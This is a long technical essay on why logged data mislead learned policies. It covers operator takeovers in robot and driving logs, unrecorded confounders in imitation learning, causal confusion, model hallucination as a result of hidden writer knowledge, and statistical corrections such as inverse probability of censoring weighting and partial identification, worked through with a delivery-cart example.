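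Every state must also offer some action that doesn't trigger a rescue. Otherwise the learner may collect rewards first and accept the penalty later. The cart meets this condition because it can always wait. It may not meet the further condition that the learner has the information used to decide when to intervene. SAILR uses the state and the proposed action, but a human operator may react to a child whom the cart's cameras can't see.

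The policy gains safety but gives up any good action that the rule forbids, and it loses more performance the more often the rule would have interrupted the best policy. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR broke safety limits far less often during training than standard safe-learning methods did, and its final policies performed well without the backup. A developer with an existing log can make the same substitution, but only if the log includes the proposed actions and marks the takeovers.

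### What robot and driving logs record in 2026

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends keeping everything, with separate records for the stretches before, during and after a takeover. The records should include what triggered the takeover, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. An episode that ends well after a takeover still counts as assisted, even if the robot finished the task itself. The survey also recommends recording the operator's purpose, because pulling a robot back from danger teaches it something different from showing it how to complete the task. A falling number of takeovers isn't necessarily progress, according to the survey, since failures may have risen over the same period.

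Several robotics projects already follow parts of this advice. *I3L* (2026) records the executed commands, the policy's proposals and a label for who was in control, with a separate label for the 15 frames before each takeover. The system in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) keeps querying the policy while a human drives the robot, so the developers can compare what the policy would have done with what the human did. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, stores whole successful episodes with a human-or-policy flag on every frame, and trains the policy only on stretches where a human supplied every action. The successful episodes are useful for training, but on their own they can't show how often the robots fail.

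Takeovers are worth this trouble because they happen where the policy is weak. *AutoIntervene* (2026) tested a method that automatically switches control between robot and operator. After two rounds of training on the resulting data, mean success over seven tasks rose by 49.1 percentage points. The method achieved higher success than collecting extra full demonstrations, and used about 74% less additional recording time.

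### Late and unnecessary takeovers

Even a fully labeled takeover can train a policy to do the wrong thing if the operator steps in late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. An operator who takes over at the last moment shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the path. Similarly, if the cart's operator usually brakes when the cart is already in the road, a policy cloned from those corrections may learn to enter the road and then brake in front of traffic.

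Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay by training a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of takeover data with low, average and high delays. A program acted as the expert because the robot is too hard for a person to control. Average reward fell from 4,165 with low delay to 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. Runs ended early about three times as often with high delay as with low. In a separate driving simulation, human experts took over late without being told to, sometimes because they didn't react in time and sometimes because they waited to see whether the car would recover.

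If operators are slow to step in, the absence of a takeover is weak evidence that the driving was safe. To address this, Zhu and colleagues propose asking the expert afterward to rate each delay from 1, for a takeover after a minor mistake, to 4, for one that came too late. A program then learns how bad each action is by comparing stretches of driving. It treats a stretch that provoked a takeover as worse than one that didn't, as long as the expert was at least as tolerant during the first. On a simulated highway, the resulting policy crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for ordinary imitation of the takeovers. With rough delay ratings, the figure was 58%. An older method, which treats driving long before a takeover as good, failed in every run.

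Operators also step in when nothing is wrong. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,162 takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities, each recorded for 30 seconds before and after the driver stepped in. Imitating these recordings directly can reinforce late reactions and discourage maneuvers that were fine. The researchers created alternative paths by moving each human correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the car's own plans, then trained a program to score the paths. For the last six seconds before a takeover, they replaced the training target with an alternative only where the alternative scored clearly higher.

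They tested the results in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers:

| Training | Success in all scenes | Success when another car cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the deployed model | 70.87% | 86.94% |
| Direct imitation of takeovers | 75.30% | 84.90% |
| Imitation of the improved targets | 81.60% | 92.65% |

Direct imitation helped overall but made the car slightly worse at handling cut-ins, which fits the concern about imperfect corrections. Success also fell by two points when the program changed 78% of the targets before takeovers instead of 34%. Even the best version failed in almost one scene in five. The surrounding traffic in these tests followed its recorded paths and couldn't react to the car, so the percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting performance on the road.

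In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a driving model that produces a short written instruction before it acts. No expert action exists for the second before a takeover, so they train the model on a written warning for that second, such as an instruction to stop and avoid a collision. In a simulator, the average time left before a potential collision was about 12% longer than with an earlier model.

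### The asthma patients

A well-known medical case shows the same problem, with doctors as the operators. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, partly to find patients hospitals could safely send home. One model produced readable rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because doctors considered them high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk about the case, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a hospital faster. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent home the patients who most needed care.

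Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, attribute the error to using data about one question to answer another. The original researchers had data on how likely patients were to survive with the usual hospital care, but they wanted to know how likely patients were to survive at home. They openly assumed that the two likelihoods would be similar for low-risk patients, but that assumption failed for patients with asthma. In terms of the cart example, the log recorded outcomes after a rescue, and the researchers wanted to use it to decide when a rescue was unnecessary.

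Cloning would have been safer than prediction here. A policy that copied the doctors' admissions would have sent asthma patients to intensive care, because the record included the reason for the doctors' caution. The cart's log leaves out what alarmed the operator, so cloning does not give the cart the same protection.

Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found the asthma pattern again with a model that people can inspect and edit, and they corrected its asthma weight by hand. Lasko and colleagues object that this fixes the model's output but leaves the swapped question in place. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, favor models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. They also describe how the problem returns once a model is in use. If the model correctly warns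 of septic shock and doctors prevent it, the log makes the warning look like a false alarm, so the models that lead to the best treatment can appear least accurate.

The original project rejected its most accurate model, a neural network, as too risky for real patients. Caruana (2017) explains that the network had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and that even if the researchers removed it, they wouldn't know what other harmful patterns remained. Collecting the data that would settle the question for asthma would be unethical, because doctors would have to withhold intensive care from patients they believe need it.

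## Logs in which the demonstrator knew more than was recorded

Even a complete, unfiltered log with no takeovers can mislead if the demonstrator acted on something that nobody recorded. Suppose a driver repeatedly reaches a blind junction. Half the time, a horn signals that a car is coming, and the driver brakes. When no horn sounds, the road is clear and the driver goes. The log contains camera images but no sound, and the images look the same in both cases.

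A policy cloned from this log can learn only that the driver brakes half the time. It matches the logged frequency of each action exactly, so its measured divergence is zero. But it stops unnecessarily at a quarter of the junctions and drives into the path of a car at another quarter, even though the log contains no collisions.

The bounds on p don't help here because they assume that an action has the same consequences whoever takes it. The driver went only when the road was clear, so going never led to a collision in the log. When the clone goes, a car is coming half the time. If the log included the horn, KL(π‖β) would be infinite, because the clone sometimes goes when the horn sounds and the driver never does. Nobody can calculate this divergence from a log without sound, however large the log is.

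Rarer cues are harder to notice. If the horn sounds at one junction in 1,000, the clone brakes at random at one junction in 1,000 and collides at almost as many. On held-out entries, "go" would be the right prediction 99.9% of the time.

Some hidden cues do no harm. Suppose a passenger tells the driver which lane to take, for reasons unrelated to traffic. The clone chooses lanes at random in the same proportions as the driver and crashes equally often, even if one lane is more dangerous. A hidden cue does harm when it is an unrecorded confounder, meaning that it influences the action and is also linked to the outcome other than through the action. An example is the child who is visible to a delivery cart's operator but not to its cameras.

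### A test for hidden influences

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. In the horn example, the approaching car has arrows to the horn and to the collision, the horn has an arrow to the driver's action, and the action has an arrow to the collision. The action and the collision are therefore connected directly and also by a detour:

action ← horn ← approaching car → collision

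The detour is called a backdoor path because it connects to the action through an arrow that points into the action. Replacing the driver with a clone removes the arrow from the horn to the action, so the clone's actions no longer correlate with the approaching car as the driver's did.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, turned this idea into a test of whether an imitator can match a demonstrator's results:

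1. Draw the graph, including the variables that the log lacks.
2. Delete every arrow that leaves the action.
3. Look for a set of logged variables, available before the action, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome.

A variable in the set blocks a path if it passes an influence along or is a common cause of its neighbors on the path. A variable with two arrows on the path pointing into it blocks the path unless the set includes that variable or something it influences.

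If the test succeeds, a policy that copies how the demonstrator acted given that set of variables produces each outcome exactly as often as the demonstrator did, even if the log doesn't record the outcome. If no suitable set exists, imitation fails in at least one world consistent with the graph, though not necessarily in the real one. Zhang and colleagues also show that the data in a log sometimes make imitation possible even when the test fails, for example when the log records an intermediate effect through which the action influences the outcome.

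*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives a driving example in which successful imitation depends on one camera. A human driver looks ahead and hears horns from cars behind and to the side. The imitating car has no microphone, but its cameras cover all directions, so it can infer from the images when a driver would have heard a horn. Every backdoor path runs through one of the surrounding cars, and the log contains all of them, so the causal graph passes the paper's test for imitability. Without the side camera, the path from the action through the horn to the car at the side and on to the outcome stays open, and the graph fails the test. In a numerical version, the driver scores 1 and every policy without the side camera scores 0.5.

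Giving a clone more information can also make it worse. In an experiment based on drone recordings of highway traffic, Zhang and colleagues let one clone see the speed of the car in front and let another also see whether the car on the left was braking. The weather affected the outcome. The car on the left reacted to the weather, but the demonstrator didn't, so a clone that responds to that car's braking drives differently in bad weather, unlike the demonstrator. On a measure that adds up the differences in outcome probabilities, the clone that saw both cars differed from the demonstrator by 0.29, compared with 0.002 for the other clone.

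Imitation may also work in some conditions and not in others. In *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) describe a driving log that omits the speed limit. A clone drives at the average of the logged speeds, which may be too fast for a winding road and too slow for a highway. In heavy traffic, though, drivers ignore the limit because they can't reach it, so the clone matches them. The ordinary test of whether imitation can work runs quickly, but the researchers prove that testing this with such conditions taken into account is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large graph.

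### Several decisions in a row

An episode usually contains many decisions, and checking them one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a driver hears on the radio which of two bridges is closed, moves into the lane for the open one, and follows that lane across. A road sign between the lane change and the bridge also shows which bridge is closed. The log contains the sign but not the radio.

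The clone has to guess the lane, so the first decision fails the test by itself. If the clone then follows its lane, as the driver seemed to do, it heads for the closed bridge half the time. If it chooses the bridge by reading the sign, being in the wrong lane doesn't matter. If it uses both the lane and the sign, the log has no examples of what to do when they disagree.

Kumor and colleagues handle this by checking the last decision first. In the graph, they then replace the demonstrator's reasons for that decision with the inputs the clone will use, check the decision before it in the altered graph, and so on. A decision passes if logged variables block its backdoor paths, or if it no longer affects the outcome given what the clone will do later. The lane change passes for the second reason. They prove that imitation is guaranteed to work if some choice of inputs makes every decision pass.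 If no choice does, imitation fails in some world consistent with the graph.

They also sampled 10,000 random worlds for each of several graphs. In a graph like the one with the bridges, clones that used every available input missed the demonstrator's average result by 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for clones that used the inputs the method chose. The gaps are small because they are averages over random worlds, most of which probably have weak hidden influences. A world built to exploit the weakness can reduce a perfect score to 0.5.

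The main limitation is that the developer has to supply the graph. A log without sound contains no evidence that horns matter, so the developer has to think of including them.

### Influences that the demonstrator didn't see either

Logs can also contain the effects of things that even the demonstrator didn't know about. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline tickets as an example. Experts set profit margins knowing about seasonal demand and special events, which the data leave out. Ticket prices also move with operating costs that the experts don't know when they set the margin. An imitator should try to work out the season but ignore the random changes in cost. The logged action is

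a = π_E(s, u) + ε

where π_E is the experts' policy, s is the logged situation, u is what only the experts saw, and ε is noise that nobody saw.

The noise affects the logged situations as well as the actions, so it doesn't average out in a large log as noise in the actions alone would. For example, a rise in fuel costs may push up both last week's price and this week's. A clone then learns that a high price should follow a high price, as if this pattern were the experts' policy rather than an effect of the noise.

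Economists deal with similar problems by using an instrument. This is a variable that is related to the input, unrelated to the noise, and able to affect the action only through the input. Shao and colleagues use the older part of the same trajectory as the instrument. If the noise at one time is unrelated to the noise k steps earlier, then what happened more than k steps ago can't contain today's noise. They therefore look for a policy π whose errors average zero whatever the older history was:

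E[ a_t − π(h_t) | h_(t−k) ] = 0

Here h_t is the whole history up to step t, and h_(t−k) is the part that ends k steps earlier. The algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model to generate the most recent k steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on these generated histories instead of the logged ones. The policy takes the whole history as input so that it can infer some of what the experts saw, such as the season.

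The policy's total reward over T steps falls short of the experts' by at most

T²·(c·ε′·ν + 2δ)

where c measures how sensitive behavior is to the noise, ε′ is the training error, ν is larger for weaker instruments, and δ measures how much of the experts' private information the history doesn't reveal. A larger log can reduce ε′ but not δ. If nothing in the history hints at a horn, this method can't recover it.

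Shao and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. The robots had to match a changing target speed that only the expert could see, while wind-like noise disturbed them. On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 1 is the expert without noise, ordinary cloning scored close to 0 in ticket pricing, even when it could use the history. A method that removed the noise but ignored the expert's private information did better, and DML-IL did best. Its advantage in ticket pricing almost disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because history that old contains little information about the present.

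The method assumes that the noise adds to the action and that the developer knows k or an upper limit on it. Developers generally can't verify k from data. The researchers warn against relying on the method in health care, where hidden influences often aren't additive. Other methods bound the damage a hidden variable could do instead of trying to recover the demonstrator's policy.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

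A cloned policy can get the demonstrator's reasons wrong even when the log contains all of them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking so well in the log, a policy may learn to brake only when the light is on. This works on held-out log entries, but on the road the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so the policy never brakes.

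The researchers call this causal misidentification, though the name causal confusion is now more common. They reproduce figures from an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one clone could see the car's recent path and another couldn't:

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out entries (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
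| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The clone that predicted the log better had about twice as many collisions, although results varied a lot between runs. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the game Pong. Adding the previous action to the screen as a small number reduced the policy's error on held-out entries but also its score in play. In both cases, a developer who chose the policy closer to the log would have chosen the worse one.

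The remedy in "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find which subset the demonstrator relied on. This can be done by asking the demonstrator about situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. The first method took far fewer questions than DAgger, but neither method works with a log alone.

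Later researchers have looked for ways to avoid new trials. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that mostly repeat the previous action, and uses only the log for training. *GABRIL* (2025) records where human demonstrators look and trains the policy to attend to the same places. The confusion can also arise without a feedback loop like the brake light. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl may find the cup by looking for the bowl.

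### A model's own actions are not evidence

Policies that take their own past actions as input can make another mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's games, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that opening a box is always followed by a prize.

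When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct probability is one half, because in every game in its training data the choice of box revealed where the prize was.

The mistake comes from treating an action that the model chose as if an informed expert had chosen it. Let θ be the position of the prize, a the action and o what the model sees afterward. After watching an expert, the right update is

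P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

When the model has chosen the action itself, it should leave out the middle factor, P(a | θ), because its choice didn't depend on θ. The action is then an intervention, and only its consequences are evidence about θ.

Ortega and colleagues show how much this matters with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model treats its own pulls as the expert's. Each time it pulls an arm, it multiplies by six the odds that this arm is the best rather than any particular other arm. If the arm then pays nothing, the model divides those odds by three, so even a losing pull doubles them and makes the model more confident in that arm. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, this model settled on a wrong arm twice. A model that treated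 its pulls as interventions found the best arm in all three.

Ortega and colleagues train a model to do this by letting it act and having an expert who knows θ say what the expert would have done at each point. A log can't replace the expert, even if it contains every possible sequence of events, because nobody knows which sequences share the same θ. The problem is negligible if the model's observations reveal θ, for example when a driving task is obvious from the camera images.

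Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested a different remedy: training the model on the results of its own actions. Their model had to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five varied. The demonstrators always knew the full code. After training on their games, the model opened the lock 16.3% of the time but predicted success far too often. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, labeled with the actual outcomes. The KL divergence between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate hardly changed, at 17.1%. The model hadn't learned the code, but it had largely stopped predicting that the lock would open. This was a very small model in an artificial game.

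Large language models show a related effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes in long tasks when their earlier mistakes are still in the text they are reading. Asking them to check their work didn't fully solve this, but hiding older steps helped. A model may be treating its earlier mistakes as evidence of a careless writer and continuing the text as that writer would, but the experiments don't establish this. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that larger models in the same study also had the problem, but that it disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering.

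### Writers who know more than the model

People who write text usually know things that the text doesn't contain. A journalist who gives the year when a bridge opened has probably looked it up. A language model trained on such articles learns that a year belongs in that sentence. If the model doesn't know which year, it still has to choose one, and it states its guess as plainly as the journalist stated the fact. With h for what the writer knew, the model's probability for a text x is

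P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h)

Sampling from this is equivalent to guessing h and then writing as if the guess were known to be true. Likewise, the clone at the blind junction in effect guesses whether a horn sounded and then acts as if that guess were known to be true.

The same mechanism affects how often a model asks questions. Suppose support staff can see customers' accounts and need to ask for an order number in only 5% of chats. A clone without access to the accounts will also ask in 5% of chats and make up the details in many of the others. Measuring its divergence from the staff's replies would not reveal this. A clone that knows more than the staff would ask too often, which is merely annoying. The clone may also lack a skill that the demonstrators have. People who are good at mental arithmetic seldom use a calculator, and a model that copies them will seldom use one even if its own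 arithmetic is poor.

If this explanation is right, a model should become more reliable when facts it can't recall are removed from its training answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stick to What You Know* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and 3,468 training conversations. They split each answer into single claims and, before training, tested whether the model could recall each factual claim. It consistently recalled 79.4% of the factual claims, and another model rewrote the answers to leave out the others.

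| | Ordinary training | Unknown claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by evidence, 500 varied subjects | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| Claims supported by evidence, 500 biographies | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Refusals, 500 biographies | 4 | 252 |
| Number of supported claims, 500 biographies | 5,061 | 2,561 |

The model became more reliable mainly by saying less. It now refused to write about half of the people, and the ordinarily trained model had made false claims about nearly all of those people. This supports the idea that a model learns from training answers when to answer as well as what to say. But more than 40% of the claims in the biographies it still wrote were unsupported.

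Hallucination probably has other causes too. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) argues that training on unfamiliar facts makes a model forget facts it had already learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Neither account rules out the effect of writers' private knowledge, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

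Developers now sometimes create this mismatch deliberately. In self-distillation, a model that can see the solution to a problem acts as the teacher, and the same model without the solution learns to match it. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the teacher could rescue 77% of failed attempts and the student only 37%. The teacher's advantage disappeared when the researchers gave it an unrelated solution. A student that can't see the solution can match only the average of what the teacher would do across the solutions the teacher might have seen.

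That average can be useless. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which an answer consists of T binary digits and is correct if they are all 0 or all 1. The teacher is given a random digit that the student can't see and recommends it at every position, so the teacher's own answers are always correct. The student starts by choosing every digit at random. Averaged over the hidden digit, the teacher's advice is also an even split between 0 and 1 at every position, so the student already matches it and learns nothing. With 20 digits, the student succeeds about once in 524,000 attempts.

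Even when the student improves, it may pick up confidence that only the teacher had reason for. A teacher that has seen the answer also stops hesitating, and according to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), the student then learns to skip reasoning that it needs. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on confidence by having Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in its answers to science questions. Self-distillation raised its average confidence from 89.7% to 97.2% and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%. The explanation predicts the rise in confidence, but overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 percentage points because accuracy rose more. Most of the overconfidence was there before this training began, so self-distillation can't have caused all of it.

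The researchers then kept the teacher's reasoning but replaced its stated confidence with the student's own success rate over several attempts at the same question. Average confidence fell to 38.2%, which was 11.8 points too low. With another version of self-distillation, the same change left average confidence only 3.3 points too low.

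## Correcting a log with methods from causal inference

A developer who knows what made a log look too safe can sometimes correct it. This requires estimating a counterfactual rate, which is how often the bad event would have occurred if nobody had deleted a record, stopped a run or rescued the system. That rate is the q used in the bounds on p.

Doctors need the same kind of answer when they consider prescribing a preventive drug. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2018) discusses statins, which help prevent heart attacks and strokes. A doctor wants to know a patient's risk without the drug, but many patients who weren't taking statins at the start of their records took them later, which lowered their risk. Leaving those patients out doesn't help, because the ones who never took statins were probably healthier. In simulations,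 every method Sperrin and colleagues tried except one based on weighting underestimated the untreated risk.

The delivery cart with a remote operator poses the same problem. Of 1,000 crossings in its log, 940 ended safely, 3 ended in a collision and 57 ended in a takeover. Dropping the takeovers leaves 3 collisions in 943 crossings, or 0.3%. That estimate is too low because the operator took over at the most dangerous crossings.

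### When a developer can ignore a missing outcome

Statisticians call a missing outcome ignorable if, among cases that look the same in the log, the cases without an outcome would have turned out like the others. Let X be everything the log records about a crossing before any takeover, and let Y be whether the crossing would have ended in a collision without the operator. Takeovers are ignorable if

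P(takeover | X, Y) = P(takeover | X)

If the operator takes over at random times for practice, the takeovers are ignorable, and dropping them introduces no bias. If the operator reacts to cyclists and the log records every cyclist, the takeovers are ignorable only if the developer accounts for the cyclists. If the operator reacts to a shout that no microphone picked up, the takeovers are nonignorable.

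Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* that a developer can't tell from the log alone which case applies. The log of 1,000 crossings would look the same whether all 57 takeovers prevented a collision or none did. Finding out requires knowing how the operators decide when to take over.

### Counting the missed cases more heavily

If the log records what the operator reacted to, a developer can use inverse probability of censoring weighting:

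1. End each record at the takeover and treat its outcome as unknown.
2. For each recorded situation, estimate the probability that the operator leaves the cart alone.
3. Give every uninterrupted crossing a weight of 1 divided by that probability.
4. Add up the weights of the collisions and divide by the total number of crossings.

Suppose the operator reacts to a cyclist on the screen, and the log shows a cyclist at 60 of the 1,000 crossings where the cart proposed to go. The operator took over at 57 of them and missed the other 3, which is 5% of the 60. Each of those 3 crossings gets a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. The other 940 crossings had no cyclist and no takeovers, so they get a weight of 1. All 3 missed crossings ended in a collision, so they count as 60 collisions in 1,000 crossings, and the estimated collision rate is 6%.

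Each crossing that the operator missed represents the similar ones that the operator interrupted. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* applies the same idea to a drug trial in which some patients switched treatments. It gives more weight to patients who didn't switch but were similar to those who did.

The method doesn't assume that every takeover prevented a collision. If the cart had avoided a collision at one of the three missed crossings, the estimate would have been 4%. A developer can also get the 6% without weights by calculating the collision rate separately for crossings with a cyclist (3 of 3) and without one (0 of 940), and then averaging the two rates over all 1,000 crossings.

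The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three collisions. That count is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 collisions per 1,000 crossings, so even if the 5% is exactly right, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 18%. The upper end can be lowered in this case because only 60 crossings ended in a collision or a takeover, which limits the unaided collision rate to about 8% even after allowing for chance.

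Better supervision makes a log harder to correct. Estimating the true rate to within about 20% takes around 100 collisions, or 33,000 crossings. If the operator misses only one dangerous crossing in 1,000, it takes about 1.7 million crossings. If the operator never misses one, the log has no collisions to weight and the method fails.

Longer episodes make the weights less stable. As *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* explains, the weight of a record that has lasted v steps is a product over those steps:

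W = 1/(1−p₁) · 1/(1−p₂) · … · 1/(1−pᵥ)

Here pₖ is the estimated probability of an interruption at step k, given that none has happened yet. If p is 1% at every step, a 100-step episode gets a weight of 2.7. If p is 10%, the weight is about 38,000, and a single episode can determine the estimate.

The paper on the ALTA-1L trial lists five assumptions behind the weights. For the cart, they are:

- The log records everything that influenced both the takeovers and the collisions.
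- In every recorded situation, the operator sometimes leaves the cart alone.
- A crossing that the operator leaves alone goes as it would have gone with no operator.
- The model of when the operator takes over is correct.
- The log has no measurement errors.

The third assumption fails if, for example, other drivers slow down because they know that someone is watching the cart.

The same weights can correct for deleted failures if some failures are still in the log. A company that wants a cleaner training set could keep a random 5% of its failures in a separate file and record that percentage. Anyone could then correct for the deletions by counting each saved failure 20 times. If the company deletes every failure and doesn't record how many there were, weighting can't correct for them.

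Suppose a new policy is within 0.01 nats of the cart's own proposals over each crossing. The KL bound then allows a collision rate of up to 1.4% if q is 0.3%, and up to 9.6% if q is the corrected 6%.

### Worst-case bounds when the cue is missing

Now suppose the log doesn't record cyclists. All 1,000 crossings then look alike, and the operator let 94.3% of them continue uninterrupted. Each of those gets the same weight, 1/0.943, so the estimate is 0.3% again. The calculation produces no warning that the weights failed to correct it.

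The log then gives only a range for the collision rate without the operator. In 1,000 crossings, the cart would have collided 3 times if none of the 57 takeovers prevented a collision, and 60 times if all of them did. The rate is therefore between 0.3% and 6%, and the width of this range, 5.7 percentage points, is the share of crossings with a takeover.

Statisticians call this partial identification. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) describes it as finding every value compatible with the data and the assumptions. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. Ten million crossings with the same proportions would still give 0.3% to 6%, although the estimates of the two ends would be more precise.

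For a safety claim, the upper end of the range matters most. A developer can report a collision rate of at most 6% without assuming anything about why the operator took over, but reporting 0.3% assumes that the crossings with takeovers were no more dangerous than the others, which is hard to believe if the operator was competent.

### Selective labels in bail and lending

A court learns whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this gap in the records the selective labels problem. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy calculated from the known outcomes may overstate how well an algorithm works for people whose outcomes are unknown.

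Judges and loan officers may differ in how cautious they are, and these differences can narrow the range. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the choice of decision-maker as an instrument, like the one for ticket prices in the previous section. The choice of judge is a valid instrument if the court assigns judges at random and the assignment affects whether the outcome is known but not the outcome itself.

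Suppose the cart company randomly assigns another 1,000 crossings to a less attentive second operator, who takes over 30 times and misses 30 collisions. This operator's log gives a range of 3% to 6%. Because of the random assignment, the cart's unaided collision rate should be the same for both operators, apart from chance. It must lie in both ranges, so it is between 3% and 6%. For any number of operators z, the rule is

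largest P(collision | z) ≤ q ≤ smallest [P(collision | z) + P(takeover | z)]

The lower end rose from 0.3% to 3% only because the second operator allowed 27 more collisions. In lending, the equivalent of those collisions is unpaid loans. No company should employ a careless operator to improve its estimates, but a company whose operators already differ can use the data.

Under a stronger assumption, the differences between decision-makers give an exact answer. With two operators, the formula of Chen and colleagues becomes

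q = [P(collision | 2) − P(collision | 1)] / [P(left alone | 2) − P(left alone | 1)]

For the cart, the formula gives (0.030 − 0.003)/(0.970 − 0.943), or 100%, which would mean that the cart collides at every crossing. The formula assumes that, among crossings with the same recorded features, how much the operators differ on a crossing is unrelated to how dangerous it is. But these operators differ only at the dangerous crossings. Chen and colleagues themselves consider the assumption implausible in many applications.

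They tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayment records. They simulated ten loan officers whose decisions depended partly on hidden information, then hid the outcomes of the loans the officers refused. Classifiers based on the range beat those trained only on the remaining outcomes, and their advantage grew as the hidden information became more influential. The range-based classifiers also beat those based on the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption held. The researchers think this is because the formula needs a ratio that is hard to estimate.

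*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) finds that the range can stay too wide to be useful when the instrument has little influence on the decisions or has fewer levels than there are treatments. But a wide range doesn't always prevent a comparison between algorithms. Liu and colleagues show that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the known outcomes are sometimes enough to find an algorithm that is more accurate for two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

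### Limiting how much the log can hide

Between trusting the log and assuming the worst, a developer can state how much more dangerous the interrupted cases might have been. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, offer a general version. In one form, it assumes that the bad outcome would have been at most Γ times as likely in the cases with missing outcomes as in similar cases with known ones. If c is the share of crossings with a takeover and r is the collision rate among the others, then

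q ≤ r · (1 − c + c·Γ)

For the cart, r is 3/943 and c is 0.057.

| Γ, the most that takeovers multiply the danger | Largest collision rate without the operator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 39 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.1% |
| 314 | 6.0% |

When Γ is 1, the takeovers are ignorable, and when Γ is 314, the limit equals the worst case. A developer can also assume a minimum for how much more dangerous the takeovers were than the other crossings. If they were between 10 and 100 times as dangerous, the rate is between 0.5% and 2.1%.

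A reviewer can also use the table in reverse, to find how much hidden danger would overturn a claim. The claim that the cart would collide at no more than 1% of crossings fails if Γ is above about 39, which requires only 7 of the 57 takeovers to have prevented a collision. Few people have an intuition about Γ, but the reviewer can ask the operators whether that many prevented collisions is likely.

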